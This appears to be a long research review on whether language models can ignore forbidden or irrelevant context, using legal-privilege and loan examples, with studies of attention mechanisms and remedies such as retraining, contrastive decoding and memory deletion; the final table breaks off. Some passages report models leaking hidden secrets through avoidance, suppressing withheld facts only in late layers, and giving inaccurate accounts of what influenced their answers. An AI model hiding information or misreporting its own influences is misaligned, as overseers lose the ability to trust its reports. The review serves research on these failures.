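Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a secret can give it away. Under the stricter order, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for unrelated secrets such as "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who read all 15 could therefore narrow down the story with that secret to the four or five not set in a lighthouse.

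The stricter order still made the secret much harder to guess. Across all seven models, readers asked to name the word without any options succeeded in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary order and 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous avoidance helped with Opus and Grok, but not much with the others. This might be enough for a company that only wants to stop outsiders from guessing its secret. It doesn't help with a privileged memo, because the other side wrote the memo, already knows what it says, and would object that it changed the brief.

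Holtzman and West also gave the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead. For Llama, readers' accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, but they detected the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy worked partly for DeepSeek and Opus and hardly at all for Sonnet. When readers had to name a word without any options, they identified the real secret in 12 of 75 stories and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one idea or the other. But with numbers this small, there would be no overlap about one time in five even if the two were unrelated.

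### How much of this carries over to legal drafting

The joke results suggest that very short outputs leave little room for a secret to have an effect. The jokes averaged about 12 words, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Long jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak for some models, including Sonnet at 72%.

The essays are closer to legal work than the stories are. They were nearly as long, at about 380 words, and the models could choose their own topics, but only Llama's essays revealed the secret. One of them, written with "violin" as the secret, praised live music. Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed form of a five-paragraph essay left the other models with fewer choices for the word to influence. A legal brief has an even more rigid form, since the court's rules set its sections and length, the facts must come from the record, and the law limits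 the available arguments. A prompt with thousands of pages of documents might also dilute the influence of any single one, whereas in the experiment the secret word was nearly all the model had to draw on.

However, the secret words had nothing to do with the task. "Violin" could influence a story only when the model was choosing between settings that were about equally good. A memo about the weaknesses of the other side's case is directly relevant to what a brief should argue, so it gives the model a reason to prefer one option, and a more capable model should be better at seeing that reason. The essay results therefore give some reassurance about irrelevant text, but very little about a privileged memo.

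The study did not test legal drafting, and its only workplace example is an illustration. In it, a company tells its AI financial assistant not to mention that the company is short of capital, and the assistant then uses phrases such as "running out of money" in a report on another subject. An alert reader could notice that wording. But if privileged text influenced the order in which a brief attacks the other side's arguments, that order would look like ordinary legal judgment.

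### A memo the brief never quotes

Suppose a food producer sues a trucking company over a spoiled shipment. The trucking company has three defences: the contract caps its liability, the producer packed the goods badly, and the producer gave notice of the damage too late. In a privileged memo, the trucking company's lawyer warns that the notice defence is the weakest, because a warehouse manager's email shows that it knew about the damage on the second day. The email isn't privileged. Both documents go to the producer's lawyers among 9,000 others.

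The producer's lawyers load everything into a model and start work. When the clawback letter arrives, they tell the model to disregard the memo and draft the brief. The brief doesn't quote or mention the memo, and it cites only documents the lawyers may use. It attacks the notice defence first, at length, and its main exhibit is the warehouse manager's email.

Checking the quotations and citations would reveal nothing wrong, but the memo may have influenced which of 9,000 documents the model looked for and where it put its effort. In the experiment on privileged conversations, judges excluded the tape but still seemed to be influenced by it, and the same could have happened with the brief. It's also possible that the memo had no influence, since a careful lawyer might have found the email and built the same argument without the memo.

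The producer's lawyers could find out by having fresh copies of the model draft the brief many times under different conditions. The numbers here are invented.

| What the model has in its context | Drafts out of 100 that attack the notice defence first |
|---|---|
| The file without the memo | 30 |
| The file, the memo and the order to disregard it | 65 |
| The file, an altered memo that calls the packing defence weakest, and the same order | 15 |

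The first row is the blinded baseline, so the residual influence is 35 percentage points. Part of that might come from the order itself, which reveals that a memo exists and that somebody thinks it matters. The altered memo controls for this, as Holtzman and West's pairs of stories do. The order is identical in the last two rows, so the 50-point difference between them must come from the memo's contents. If both rows had been 65, the model would have been reacting to the order or to the mere presence of a memo.

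The model could also overcorrect. If only 5 of the drafts written with the real memo led with the notice defence, the model would be avoiding an argument it would often have found without the memo. The producer would then have a worse brief because of the trucking company's mistake. The rule forbids using the memo, but it doesn't require the recipient to give up arguments that the rest of the file supports.

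The trucking company's lawyers have a harder job because they see only one brief. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that the model had the memo in its context when it drafted the brief. Using the invented figures, a brief that leads with the notice defence raises that probability to 65/(65 + 30), or about 68%. That might justify asking questions, but it is weak proof of a violation.

The order of events also matters. If the model had outlined the brief before the clawback letter arrived, the outline would still rank the notice defence first after the memo was gone. Lawyers have the same problem with their own notes. The civil rule lets recipients sequester or destroy a document instead of returning it, partly because they may already have worked it into their trial preparation. Under Ohrimenko's rule for chat histories, the lawyers would also have to remove the outline and anything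 the model wrote after reading it.

But they should probably not destroy the log of the conversation. It is the best record of what the model had read when it wrote each part of the brief, and without it nobody could reconstruct the conditions for a test. The National Law Review warns that prompts and outputs can be evidence that litigants have a duty to preserve. Locking the log away would keep the memo out of use and still let a judge examine how the model came to lead with the notice defence.

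## What happens inside the model when it is told to ignore something

A conversation log shows what was in a model's context, but not how the model used it. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can measure the internal states as the model runs, or change one part and see how the answer changes. These experiments provide evidence about whether failures to ignore information come from the transformer's design or from the way developers currently train it. More training could fix a failure caused by current training methods, but could only partly make up for a limit in the design.

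### Does nonzero attention make disregarding impossible?

One short argument puts the limit in the design. Softmax turns an attention head's scores for the tokens into weights:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The exponential of any number is positive, so no weight is exactly zero. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) concludes that softmax attention can never fully rule out an unimportant input, and *r-softmax* (2023) makes the same point. On this argument, no instruction can keep the sentence about the parents' wealth out of the calculation.

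The premise is true of standard transformers, but it doesn't follow that the answer must change. A token that scores 10 points below another gets about 1/22,000 of the other's attention weight. In the invented loan example, the blinded log odds of approval were 1.0, so shifting them by less than 1.0 can't make "no" the more likely answer. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) describes conditions under which training pushes softmax attention towards selecting one token and suppressing the rest.

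A large attention weight doesn't imply a large influence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, which is usually a marker with no meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to a head, it puts its weight on the marker, which is in effect a learned way to ignore everything else.

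Janiak and colleagues found that networks can also learn to cancel a contribution. If one head adds 0.3 to the log odds because a sentence mentions the parents' wealth, and a later head subtracts 0.3, that sentence has no net effect.

Small influences still matter when the model is nearly split between answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report that irrelevant context can flip individual answers while overall accuracy looks stable. A nonzero weight is therefore a good reason to measure the influence, but it doesn't show how large the influence is.

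*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight, and its models handle long inputs better. But an attention head of this kind drops the lowest-scoring tokens. The parents' wealth may score high because it helps predict repayment, and the head would then keep it unless the bank's instruction lowered its score. Even zero weight wouldn't guarantee that the model ignores a piece of text. In Lorup's experiment, private text affected a reader that had no direct access to it, through the stored states of other words.

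### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues traced how the sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the score (logit) a model gives "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. They compared runs with and without such sentences in five open base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's logit by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6.

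As the text passes through the layers, the model's feed-forward blocks add associated information to each word. They added about as much to "Germany" with the irrelevant sentence as without it, so the problem doesn't start with the model losing what it knows about Germany. But they also added information to "Computers", a subject that had nothing to do with the question.

Some attention heads then copy content from the irrelevant words to the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. To confirm this, Kukreja and colleagues kept a head's attention weights fixed and replaced the information it received from one word with information from another. The head's output shifted towards the new word.

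Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to text that could answer the question. They put about 1% of their attention on unrelated filler, compared with 19 to 27% on the answer when the context stated it. Yet support for Berlin still fell, so the selectivity of these heads wasn't enough to prevent this.

When the researchers blocked attention in the middle layers from the last position to the irrelevant text, the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. When they instead replaced what the attention heads in those layers wrote at the last position with what the same heads wrote in a run without the text, they recovered 41 to 90% of the loss caused by the text in four of the five models. Presumably the irrelevant text had already changed other states that these heads depend on, such as those of the question's words. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, a short irrelevant sentence raised support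 for the right answer, and the replacement had no effect with longer passages.

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for attention heads that attend to the irrelevant text and support the right answer less when that text is present. Most of these "intrusion heads" are in the late layers. The information they copy from the irrelevant text promotes words like "Computers" but barely lowers "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" loses support mainly because the same heads contribute less from the question. This loss is much smaller when the comparison is with neutral filler of the same length, so part of the harm may come from having any extra text before the question.

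The researchers tested three fixes on four of the models, using two sets of maths problems, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages and another set about medical abstracts.

| Change inside the model | Needs a run without the irrelevant text | Average share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop about 10 intrusion heads attending to the context | No | 56.9% |
| Stop 20 heads, including some that also pick up useful evidence | No | 30.5% |
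| Replace the whole state at the last position | Yes | 97.6% |

The 97.6% is less impressive than it looks because, in three of the four models, the researchers replaced the state at layer 30 of 32, when the computation was nearly finished. This was close to copying the answer from a run without the text. The result shows that they could undo the text's effect at the last position, but someone who already has a run without the text could use its answer.

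The first repair provides better evidence about the cause. Every head uses softmax, but blocking about 1% of them recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, so the problem depends heavily on what particular heads have learned to do. The exact share recovered is uncertain. For the medical questions, it is 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% in an appendix that compares all three repairs on the same cases. The repair also requires someone to specify which text to block. When a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

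*Llama See, Llama Do* found other heads that make a model more likely to repeat any word in its context, even a random one. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 heads it lists. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off a small set of heads shared across question types improved accuracy with distracting text in five of six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The instruction-tuned models came closest to their accuracy without the text, ending within a few points of it.

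Kukreja and colleagues never told their models to ignore anything, and the base models would not reliably have followed such an instruction. Their work shows how useless text gets into an answer, but not whether telling the model to ignore that text would keep it out.

### What a ban on a concept does

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied instructions by giving Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an added instruction. For this request, the added instruction told the model not to mention white bears, not to describe the animal, not to mention something unrelated such as flowers, or to include a white bear. The study covered 17 concepts and 136 requests.

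To see whether the banned concept was present inside the model, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal states, without changing the model. For a state h, theirs computes

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b come from training on examples with and without the concept.

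The probe's average score at the last position in the text peaked at 0.67 in layer 3 when the prompt banned the concept, compared with 0.39 when the prompt didn't name it. The difference shrank in later layers. With the states averaged over all positions instead, the probe could still detect the concept through nearly the whole network.

This is weaker evidence of a failure than it sounds, because a model has to process the words "white bear" to follow an instruction about them. When the researchers took readings only at positions linked to the concept, the probe scored 0.802 at the input, before the first layer. The score was the same whether the prompt banned the concept or asked for it, so at that stage the probe was only detecting the words of the prompt. Banning a description instead of the name doesn't solve this, because the description also evokes the concept.

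The more important test is whether the ban changed what the model wrote. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that 48.3% of texts explicitly mentioned the concept when the model was asked for it, 10.0% did when the prompt didn't name it, and none did under the ban. But their method excludes texts that break the ban, and 33 of the 408 texts written under it are missing from the results. If all 33 broke the ban, the real rate was about 8%.

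Texts written under the ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept, with an average similarity of 0.285, compared with 0.273 when the prompt didn't name the concept. The difference of 0.012 is a standardised effect of 0.23, or about a quarter of the typical variation between pairs of texts. If that variation follows a bell curve, the text written under the ban would be the closer one in about 59% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

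Even this small effect may not come from the banned concept. In a control where the instruction banned something unrelated, the text was slightly more similar to the concept (0.297) than when the instruction banned the concept itself. This comparison is also flawed, because 12.3% of the control texts mentioned the concept outright, while the researchers had excluded such texts from the other group. The study therefore gives little reason to think that banning a concept makes the text more similar to it.

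Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find the strong rebound that Wegner described in people. The concept was most readable when the prompt asked for it, less so under a ban, and least when the prompt left it out. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, however, report a rebound just after an order not to mention something, and the rebound grew stronger with longer distracting text. They traced it to a few middle-layer attention heads that amplify the forbidden word after earlier layers have suppressed it. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found some middle-layer heads that attended more to the concept under a ban than when the prompt asked for it, although overall attention to the concept was slightly lower under a ban.

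Results from a larger model are more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models wrote an unrelated sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about a certain word. The internal trace of the word was stronger when the models were told to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the trace was present during the computation but fell to its baseline level by the final layer, before the model chose its next word. The paper suggests that a strong prediction of the next word could outweigh everything else, so the fading may not be deliberate suppression. Either mechanism would be acceptable for the bank if the decision came out the same.

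### When the model has the new value but gives the old one

Models sometimes answer with an outdated value even though the new one is in their context. Guo and colleagues tested whether the new value was still present inside the model when this happened. They trained a probe to pick a user's current preference out of 21 possible values. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. For probes trained on shuffled labels, the average was between 3.2% and 6.4%.

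The probe's score was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information had weakened a little, but most of it was still available. However, a probe can't show that the model itself uses the information, because the probe has learned its own way to read it.

Of Qwen's attention to old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and may be zero, so attention at the answer doesn't explain both models' errors in the same way.

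To test for a cause, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and made a version of each that it answered correctly. They kept every old value in place but changed the name of the variable it belonged to, as if the $48,000 on page two were a different applicant's salary. The old values were still in the context but were no longer possible answers to the question, so the mere presence of old text had not caused the failures.

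The researchers then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the model's preference moved from the old value towards the current one. On average, copying the late-layer states restored 78.1% of the difference, while copying early or middle states restored none. Copying the keys of the old values, which determine how well those values match the question, restored 49.2%. Copying the key of the current value made the failure worse.

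Their mathematical model explains how old values can win together even when each one is weaker than the current value. If the head copies whatever it attends to, then

odds of the current value = exp(current score) / sum of exp(score) over the old values

Suppose the current value scores 2 points higher than each old one. It wins 88% of the time against one old value but only 42% of the time against ten, although its score hasn't changed.

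This is the strongest version of the argument from nonzero attention, because many small weights can add up to a large one. But it depends on the current value's lead staying fixed. With a lead of 5 points, the current value would win 94% of the time against ten old values, and a network could learn to increase the lead as old values accumulate. Guo and colleagues describe their result about position as showing that the architecture provides no guarantee, not that transformers can't do the task.

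Directly raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%, with no change to the weights or the text. Every answer that was already correct stayed correct. A separate program had already worked out which value was current, so the experiment shows only that the model can use the right value once something points to it.

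Whether a repair works can also depend on when the question is asked. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, correcting the key of the updated value fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update. It fixed only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. A model that handles a correction properly at first could therefore still get it wrong later in the conversation.

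### What a model can report about its own influences

If a model had reliable access to what influenced its answer, the bank could find out whether the parents' wealth had played a part by asking the model. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* tested for such access in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers deleted one earlier word at a time from a model's reasoning and noted when the deletion changed the model's most likely next word. They then showed the model the reasoning with that word marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word.

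In one case, the model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered that to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely word at 12.1%. When asked about the deletion, the model predicted no change.

Across three sets of questions, the two Qwen models wrongly predicted no change for 31.3 to 79.7% of such words, and the two Gemma models for 10.7 to 46.4%. The larger model in each family did no better overall. In a second test, on how words in the prompt affect the whole response, the rates were 9.1 to 68.0%. But that test's instructions stated that common function words are almost always filler, which may have caused some of the wrong answers.

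The task is also harder than it looks because a trivial edit can change which of two almost equally likely next words ranks first, and nobody could predict that by reading the text. Other models and human annotators largely agreed with the models' judgments. This suggests that the models judged the marked words by whether they seemed to matter, much as an outside reader would, and had little or no access to their own computation.

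A model can contain information that it can't report. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) found that models' internal states contain information about which words in a sentence a speaker would stress, but the models were poor at identifying those words when asked. Putting 500 examples in the prompt raised Qwen3.8 27B's score only from 60.5% to 63.5%.

A model can also dismiss a text as irrelevant and still write a different amount of reasoning because of it. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models solved maths problems with long irrelevant passages in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning briefly noted that the extra text was irrelevant. The researchers found no sign that the text's content had affected the solution, but the amount of reasoning the models wrote changed significantly.

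### What would separate a built-in limit from a learned one

Some of the constraints are built in, such as the one-way flow of information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports that models did more than 14 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after. Because information flows one way, a model given the passage last has to process the options without it.

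Other evidence points to learning. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) trained models to answer from either the context or their own knowledge, as the prompt instructed. The researchers found a single direction in one layer's internal state that controlled the choice. Moving the state along that direction also switched the behaviour of related models without this training, including base models. So the control already existed, and the extra training apparently taught the model to connect it to an instruction. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, similarly raised and lowered the effect of context on moral judgments by editing internal states.

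That control sets how much a model relies on the context in general, but the bank needs the model to ignore one sentence and use the rest of the file. Four experiments would help show whether training could produce this finer control.

| Experiment | Result that suggests a built-in limit | Result that suggests a learned habit |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same transformer in several ways to match its blinded baseline, then test it on new kinds of text | Every method stops at a similar residual influence | At least one method brings it close to zero |
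| Train two models on the same data, one with softmax and one whose attention can be exactly zero | Only the softmax model keeps a residual influence | Both keep it, or both lose it |
| Put the same instruction before the text and then after it | The influence disappears only when the instruction comes first | The position makes little difference |
| Increase the number of competing passages | The influence grows in the same way however the model was trained | Training keeps it flat |

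A single success in the first experiment would be stronger evidence than many failures, because it would show that a transformer's design allows it to learn to disregard text. Researchers would also need to repeat Kukreja and colleagues' analysis on models that follow instructions, once with an order to ignore the irrelevant sentence and once with the same order but no such sentence. If the intrusion heads stopped attending to the sentence, the instruction would be blocking its influence. If they still attended to it but later layers removed its effect, the model would be correcting for it, which Christian and Mazor doubt models can do accurately.

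These tests should include facts that are true, relevant and forbidden. The internal studies described here used irrelevant sentences, banned concepts and outdated values. A model could learn to filter out all three and still use the parents' wealth, because the attention heads that pick up useful evidence would be working as intended.

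## Training, decoding and removal as remedies

If attention heads that pick up useful evidence also pick up the parents' wealth, something else has to keep that wealth from affecting the decision. A developer can train the model to treat forbidden text differently, or change how the system chooses words from the model's scores. Anyone who controls the prompt can remove the text. Researchers designed most published methods for related problems, such as irrelevant search results and slow processing of long prompts, so applying them to the loan file requires some extrapolation.

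### Training on text that should not count

In 2023 experiments, Li, Rawat and colleagues trained a model on questions from four public datasets, paired with different kinds of passage. The model had to give the passage's answer if there was one, even when the researchers had swapped in a false one. If the passage was irrelevant, it had to repeat the answer it had given before the training without seeing a passage. It also had to label the source of its answer. For example, one question asked how British art had survived in Normandy, and came with a passage about Norman art in Britain. A model without this training copied "stonework and metalwork" from the passage, while the trained one replied "In museums (irrelevant context)".

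The largest model they trained, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, avoided copying from irrelevant passages 1.6 times as often as before training. But they counted a success whenever the passage contained fewer than half of the words in the model's answer, excluding common words. An irrelevant passage could change the answer and still count as ignored if the model didn't borrow its words. The score doesn't show how close the model came to the blinded baseline, which was the target of the training.

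Training on passages that didn't support the required answer made a model much less likely to use its context. After training on data with many such passages, a smaller PaLM model followed a passage that contradicted its own knowledge only 15% of the time, compared with 52% after training on the cleanest data. A bank that trained its model on badly labelled files could end up with one that also ignores relevant information, such as the applicant's salary.

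Li, Rawat and colleagues left a more direct method for future work. At each training step, the system would run the model with and without the irrelevant passage and penalise the difference:

penalty = distance between (answer with the passage) and (answer without it)

If the prompt with the passage also contained an order to disregard it, this penalty would measure how much the passage still influenced the model. The formula doesn't require the passage to be irrelevant, so a developer could apply the penalty to a passage about the parents' wealth. The training files would have to include some in which the rules allow family money to be considered. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore it everywhere, including on the guarantor form.

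*When Context Misleads* trained models to make a similar distinction, using pairs of prompts that share a question and a right answer. The worked examples in one prompt follow the rule that applies, while those in the other follow a rule that the text presents as private, hypothetical or not in use. The training corrects only the final answer, so the model has to work out from the wording whether the examples' rule applies.

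The table covers only answers that matched the real rule or the false one, and shows the share that matched the real rule. The middle column is for MetaICL, a standard way of training models to learn from examples.

| Model | Before training | After standard training | After training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 36.87% |
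| Llama3.1-8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 43.33% |

The pairs did not improve the smallest model's score but more than doubled Llama's. When the researchers left out every prompt with an inapplicable rule, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 17.25%, well below its starting score.

They also checked whether the trained model had only learned to disregard rules labelled with words like "private". They wrote two versions of each prompt, one calling the rule private and the other calling it official, and both versions said the rule applied to the question. Qwen3-8B gave the same kind of answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, so it wasn't simply reacting to the label.

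All of these questions have a right answer that the model can use instead, such as the real formula for force. A loan decision has no such answer, so a developer would have to use answers produced without the forbidden information as the training targets. Neither study did this for facts that were true, relevant and forbidden.

### Training a model to say "forgot"

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained models to withhold a fact on request. The user puts a word such as "Paris" between special markers at the start of the prompt. If the model then gets a question whose answer is Paris, it should reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should answer the same question normally. The training adds up two penalties:

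penalty when the question concerns the marked word = −log P("forgot")

penalty when it doesn't = −log P(correct answer)

Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters withheld 85% of the marked facts and answered 80% of the unrelated questions when tested on questions about authors, like those in its training. On general-knowledge questions, it withheld 92.3% of the marked facts but answered only 42.7% of the unrelated questions, some of which it may never have been able to answer. The scores for questions about authors each seem to be based on only about 20 questions.

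With five examples in the prompt and no training, the model withheld 90% of the marked facts about authors but answered only 25% of the unrelated questions. With a plain instruction, it scored zero on both measures. A model that only failed to forget should still have answered the unrelated questions, so the zeros probably have more to do with the strict answer format.

The claim that models "pretend to forget" is based on their internal states. Takashiro and colleagues took the state after each layer and applied the model's final word-scoring step to it, as if the computation had ended there. In the middle layers, "Paris" scored higher than "forgot" even when Paris was the marked word, and "forgot" scored higher only in the last layer.

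One weakness of this evidence is that the score for how often the right answer appeared across the layers depends on how the researchers read the layers' states, as well as on what the states contain. In one variant, they trained only the last layer, and the score was zero in nearly every test, even though the earlier layers were unchanged and so can't have lost the information. The word "pretend" also suggests an intention, which a late change of output doesn't show.

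It wouldn't matter to the bank how late the model suppressed a fact as long as the decision came out right, but "forgot" isn't a decision. That reply can also reveal the secret, since a user who marks "Paris", asks where the Eiffel Tower is and gets "forgot" has learned the answer. And the method withholds facts the model learned in training, so success wouldn't show that the method can keep a sentence in a loan file from affecting an approval.

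### A gate for outdated values

A newer approach trains an extra component to reduce attention to old values. In Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, this component is called SleepGate. It flags stored entries that a later entry about the same thing seems to replace, and gives every entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. The system then adjusts the attention scores:

new attention score = old attention score + 5 × ln(r)

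Because softmax takes exponentials, this multiplies an entry's weight by r⁵ before softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. An entry with a retention score of 0.01 keeps about one ten-billionth of its former weight.

With SleepGate, a tiny network of 793,000 parameters found the current value 97% of the time at the study's interference level of 10. Without it, the same network stayed below 18% at every level tested. But ordinary language models handle a few old values well, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how much a large model would gain. The gate is designed to find entries that later ones have replaced. Nothing in the loan file replaces the parents' wealth, so a bank would need a gate trained on its own rules.

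### Contrasting two runs

Other methods leave the model alone and change how the system uses its scores. Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, makes a model rely more on a document. The system computes the score of each possible next word twice, with the document and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

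When α is zero, this is ordinary decoding. In the paper's example, Meta's LLaMA had a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many the country had won, it still answered "Two" from its training. A positive α favours words that the document made more likely. On a test with altered passages, setting α to 1 raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 9.6% to 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA.

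A negative α would instead reduce the document's influence, though Shi, Han and colleagues didn't try this. In the invented loan example, the log odds of approval were 2.2 with the sentence about the parents and 1.0 without it, so a negative α would lower them from 2.2 towards 1.0.

| α | Calculation | Adjusted log odds of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 2.2 − 1 × 1.0 | 3.4 (97%) |
| 0 | 1 × 2.2 − 0 × 1.0 | 2.2 (90%) |
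| −0.5 | 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 | 1.6 (83%) |
| −1 | 0 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.0 | 1.0 (73%) |
| −1.5 | −0.5 × 2.2 + 1.5 × 1.0 | 0.4 (60%) |

At −1, the adjusted score equals the blinded baseline because the run with the sentence drops out of the calculation. The method therefore needs the same run that removal would use, and anyone who has that run can use its answer directly. Going past −1 overcorrects.

Values between 0 and −1 might still help someone discount a text, such as an unverified complaint, without ignoring it. This works best for a one-word answer, because in a longer reply the runs with and without the text both take the words written so far as input. Any influence the text had on the opening sentences therefore also reaches the run without it.

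Strong settings have a further problem, which *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes for contrastive methods in general. A word that one run considers almost impossible can get an enormous boost. At α = −2, the adjusted probability is proportional to

(probability without the text)² / (probability with the text)

Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 50% without the text and 60% with it, while an odd word has 0.1% without the text and 0.0001% with it. The formula gives the sensible word 0.42 and the odd word 1, so it ranks the odd word higher. The usual safeguard is to choose only among words that are already plausible without the text. With or without this safeguard, the system needs the model's word probabilities, which commercial services often restrict.

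### Rewriting the prompt

In 2023 Weston and Sukhbaatar tested System 2 Attention, their method of answering from a rewritten prompt, on 200 factual questions, most of which included the user's opinion about the answer. In one, the user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed and made up some history of Depp's time in the band. After the rewrite removed the suggestion, the model correctly named Keanu Reeves.

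The last column of the table is calculated from the scores.

| What the model answered from | Correct | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the opinion | 62.8% | |
| Same prompt, told to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% | 46% |
| Original prompt and rewrite together | 74.5% | 61% |
| Rewrite alone | 80.3% | 91% |
| Prompt that never had the opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

The third row is the most informative because the model had a clean version in its context and still did worse than when it had only the clean version.

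The 46% figure also makes the instruction look more effective than it was. The instructed model got only 38% right when the user suggested a wrong answer and 92% right when the user suggested the right one, compared with 82% when the prompt had no opinion. The opinion still influenced the model in both cases, but the two effects partly cancel in an average.

Rewriting a prompt can also remove more than intended. In another test, the model commented on an argument after the user had said whether they liked it. On a five-point scale of neutrality, its comments scored 2.23 with the user's opinion present and 3.0 when the prompt had never contained it. With the rewritten prompt they scored 3.82, probably because the rewrite had also toned down the argument itself. The extra neutrality may be welcome in a commentator, but it differs from how the model responds when it has never seen the opinion.

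Weston and Sukhbaatar warned that weaker models sometimes copied text badly, for example by cutting off the end of a long poem. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids copying. The system divides a long document into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. The model writes which segment to read next, and the software hides the others until the model selects them. With this method, Google's Gemma-4-31B attended to 45.8% less text while answering, and its average accuracy fell from 86.49% to 85.09%.

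Ho and colleagues built this method to save computing time, and it would be an unreliable way to make a model disregard text. The model processes the whole document before it hides anything, so the stored states of later segments already contain some information from earlier ones. The model can also return to the full document at any time, and everything it has written so far stays visible. The method hides whole segments, so hiding the sentence about the parents would also hide a few pages of the loan file.

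### Clearing text the model has already read

People often notice a problem with a passage only after the model has processed it. An agent may learn that a search result was out of date, or that instructions it loaded were malicious. Deleting the passage and recomputing everything after it is exact, but slow when a short passage comes early in a long context.

*KVEraser* does not recompute the stored states of the later text, which still carry traces of the deleted passage. It replaces only the passage's own states with artificial ones. To train the component that produces them, the researchers first had the model continue a prompt that never contained the passage. They then trained the component to produce states that made the same continuation likely. In effect, it learns to counteract the traces in the later text.

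KVEraser nearly matched full recomputation on the kinds of task it was trained for, and it did better than other shortcuts on unfamiliar tasks. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time KVEraser needed rose by 29.6%, while the time for recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

Christian and Mazor doubted whether a model can correct for an influence it has already absorbed. KVEraser does this accurately, but it learned to do so from thousands of clean answers, and someone still has to mark the passage. Its success is therefore little evidence that a model could do the same on request.

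Neither KVEraser nor full recomputation changes words the model has already written, such as a summary calling the applicant "financially well supported". Recomputing would produce exactly the right internal states for a file that still contains the summary. The same is true of the model's notes to itself and its choice of which documents to open, if the results are still in the file.

### Requests to delete facts from an agent's memory

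Removing information is harder with agents that work with someone over weeks, because they keep information in a separate store and bring it back into the context when it seems relevant. Some systems keep the same fact in the original message, in a list of extracted facts and in a compressed note, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

Xie and colleagues tested whether systems with memory delete what users ask them to. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long invented conversations with 135 requests to forget something. Some requests cover one fact, and others cover a period of time or a whole category, such as everything medical. A few cover a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from other facts. To meet a request in full, a system must have stored the information, stop giving it out, resist attempts to extract it, and keep unrelated memories. It must also remain able to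 learn new facts of the same kind.

No system met more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The table gives results for systems running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model with the best overall scores. "Full context" means the model had the whole conversation in its context and no separate memory.

| System | Withheld the fact when asked | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction | Requests met in full |
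|---|---|---|---|---|
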